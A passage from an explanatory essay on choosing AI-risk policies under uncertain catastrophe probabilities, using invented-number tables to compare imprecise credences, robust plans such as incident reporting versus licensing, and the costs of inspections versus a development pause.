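The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The table uses invented numbers for two policies. Each policy removes a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000.

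| Policy | Cost | Worthwhile above | Net benefit if the risk is 2% | Net benefit if the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 1% | +10 | +390 |
| Expensive | 100 | 10% | −80 | +300 |

The official should adopt the cheap policy, because her whole range is above 1%. Two advisers who estimate the risk at 2% and 40% can agree on this and stop arguing about the number. But her range doesn't settle whether to adopt the expensive policy, because it extends both below and above 10%.

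The main objection to imprecise credences is that they can leave a person with no guidance in cases like this. She could add a rule for choosing, but reasonable rules disagree:

- **Minimise the worst expected loss.** At 40%, the expected loss is 4,000 without the policy and 3,700 with it, including its cost. She should adopt it.
- **Change nothing unless every estimate in the range favours the change.** At 2% the policy does more harm than good, so she should reject it.
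- **Accept any option that is best on at least one estimate.** She may do either.

She has avoided an arbitrary choice of number but now has to make a choice of rule that may be just as arbitrary.

New evidence may not narrow the range either. If a worrying test result is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, Bayes' rule moves 2% to about 8% and 40% to about 73%, which widens the range. A reassuring result of the same strength moves the ends to about 0.5% and 14%, a narrower range that still includes the 10% threshold. A range from 0% to 100% can never narrow this way, because Bayes' rule leaves both ends unchanged.

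To learn anything from her range, she has to exclude the extremes and defend the endpoints she chooses. If she starts it at 0.5% instead of 2%, she can no longer use it to decide whether to adopt even the cheap policy.

A range is still useful for deciding whether to look for more evidence. If all the reasonable estimates are on one side of the threshold, better forecasts won't change the decision. If they are on both sides, it may be worth paying for research before choosing, unless waiting is too dangerous.

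### Policies that do acceptably across the range

Robust decision-making starts with policies instead of probabilities. Analysts test each policy under many assumptions, find out when it fails badly, and try to improve it. They look for a policy that does acceptably in every plausible case, even if it is never the best.

In this example with invented numbers, a catastrophe again counts as a loss of 10,000. Accident reporting rules cost 5 and remove 5% of the risk. Licensing all advanced AI costs 300 and removes 30%. A combined plan starts with reporting and prepares a licensing law that takes effect only if serious warning signs appear. The preparation costs 10. Suppose the signs appear only if the risk is 40%, and that the late licensing costs another 200 and brings the total reduction to 25%.

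| Net benefit compared with doing nothing | Risk is 2% | Risk is 10% | Risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | +5 | +45 | +195 |
| Licensing now | −240 | 0 | +900 |
| Reporting, then licensing if warnings appear | −5 | +35 | +785 |

The combined plan is never the best option, but it is never more than 115 behind the best one. Licensing now can be 245 behind, and reporting rules alone can be 705 behind. But the combined plan depends on a warning arriving in time. If the risk is 40% and no warning comes, its benefit falls from 785 to 185.

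Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* lists measures they expect to help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies.

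The remaining 25% is harder because some measures help in one future and do harm in another. If people can keep AI under control, making powerful models freely available helps defenders and stops a few companies from becoming too powerful. If they can't, making the models freely available could release a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Restricting access has the opposite advantages and dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and say governments should, for now, cautiously promote wide availability. That policy isn't robust by their own standard, because it makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely. They too depend on a judgement of probability.

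*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restricting access to AI models delays dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. It favors spending money instead on securing hospitals and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic biology. It also argues that governments should need stronger reasons for measures that act before any harm has happened, burden companies instead of criminals, or bypass normal lawmaking.

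Their examples concern people who misuse AI. The same defences might do much less against a system that is out of control and more capable than the defenders. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so even a few months may be valuable if people use them well.

### What difference would a policy make?

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it, so a forecast has to include a guess about their response. Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the risk at 10% and expect governments to regulate AI.

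| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of regulation | 80% | 80% |
| Risk with regulation | 5% | 10% |
| Risk without regulation | 30% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 10% | 10% |

Ana thinks regulation lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and Ben thinks it achieves nothing. A minister who hears only that both put the overall risk at 10% can't tell that they disagree about regulation. If she finds 10% reassuring and drops the regulation, then on Ana's view she has raised the risk to 30%.

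Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes this point about asteroids. If the risk of an impact is near zero only because people would deflect the asteroid, people still need to prepare. Scientists can at least estimate how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody took countermeasures. The commenter doubts that anyone can do this for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them, and concludes that probabilities are useless here.

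To choose a policy, a government only has to compare the effects of its actual options. It doesn't have to know what would happen if nobody did anything about safety.

Suppose the American government is choosing between two policies, with invented costs and effects. Inspecting advanced systems before release costs $50 billion and removes 5% of the risk. A two-year pause costs $1 trillion and removes 20%. Charles Jones puts the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, so each percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans.

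| Overall risk | Points removed by inspections | Net benefit of inspections | Points removed by a pause | Net benefit of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | $17 trillion | 2 | $67 trillion |
| 1% | 0.05 | $1.7 trillion | 0.2 | $5.8 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | $120 billion | 0.02 | −$320 billion |

Inspections always remove more risk per dollar, but the pause has the larger net benefit if the overall risk is above about 0.2%. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% should therefore both favor the pause. The estimate could change the choice only for someone who thinks the risk may be as low as 0.1%.

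The estimated effect of the pause matters much more. Suppose the pause would drive development into secret projects and so raise the risk by a twentieth instead of lowering it by a fifth. With an overall risk of 10%, it would then do about $17 trillion of harm on top of its cost. A higher p(doom) would make the pause look even worse, so people who think a catastrophe is more likely should oppose it more strongly.

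Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could well backfire, while supporters of a pause think it would make people safer. Past restrictions provide some evidence. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the United States once limited exports of encryption software and later gave up most of those controls. They think that limits on nuclear weapons have worked better because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Someone who favours a pause could reply that advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, but would then have to show that governments can track them.
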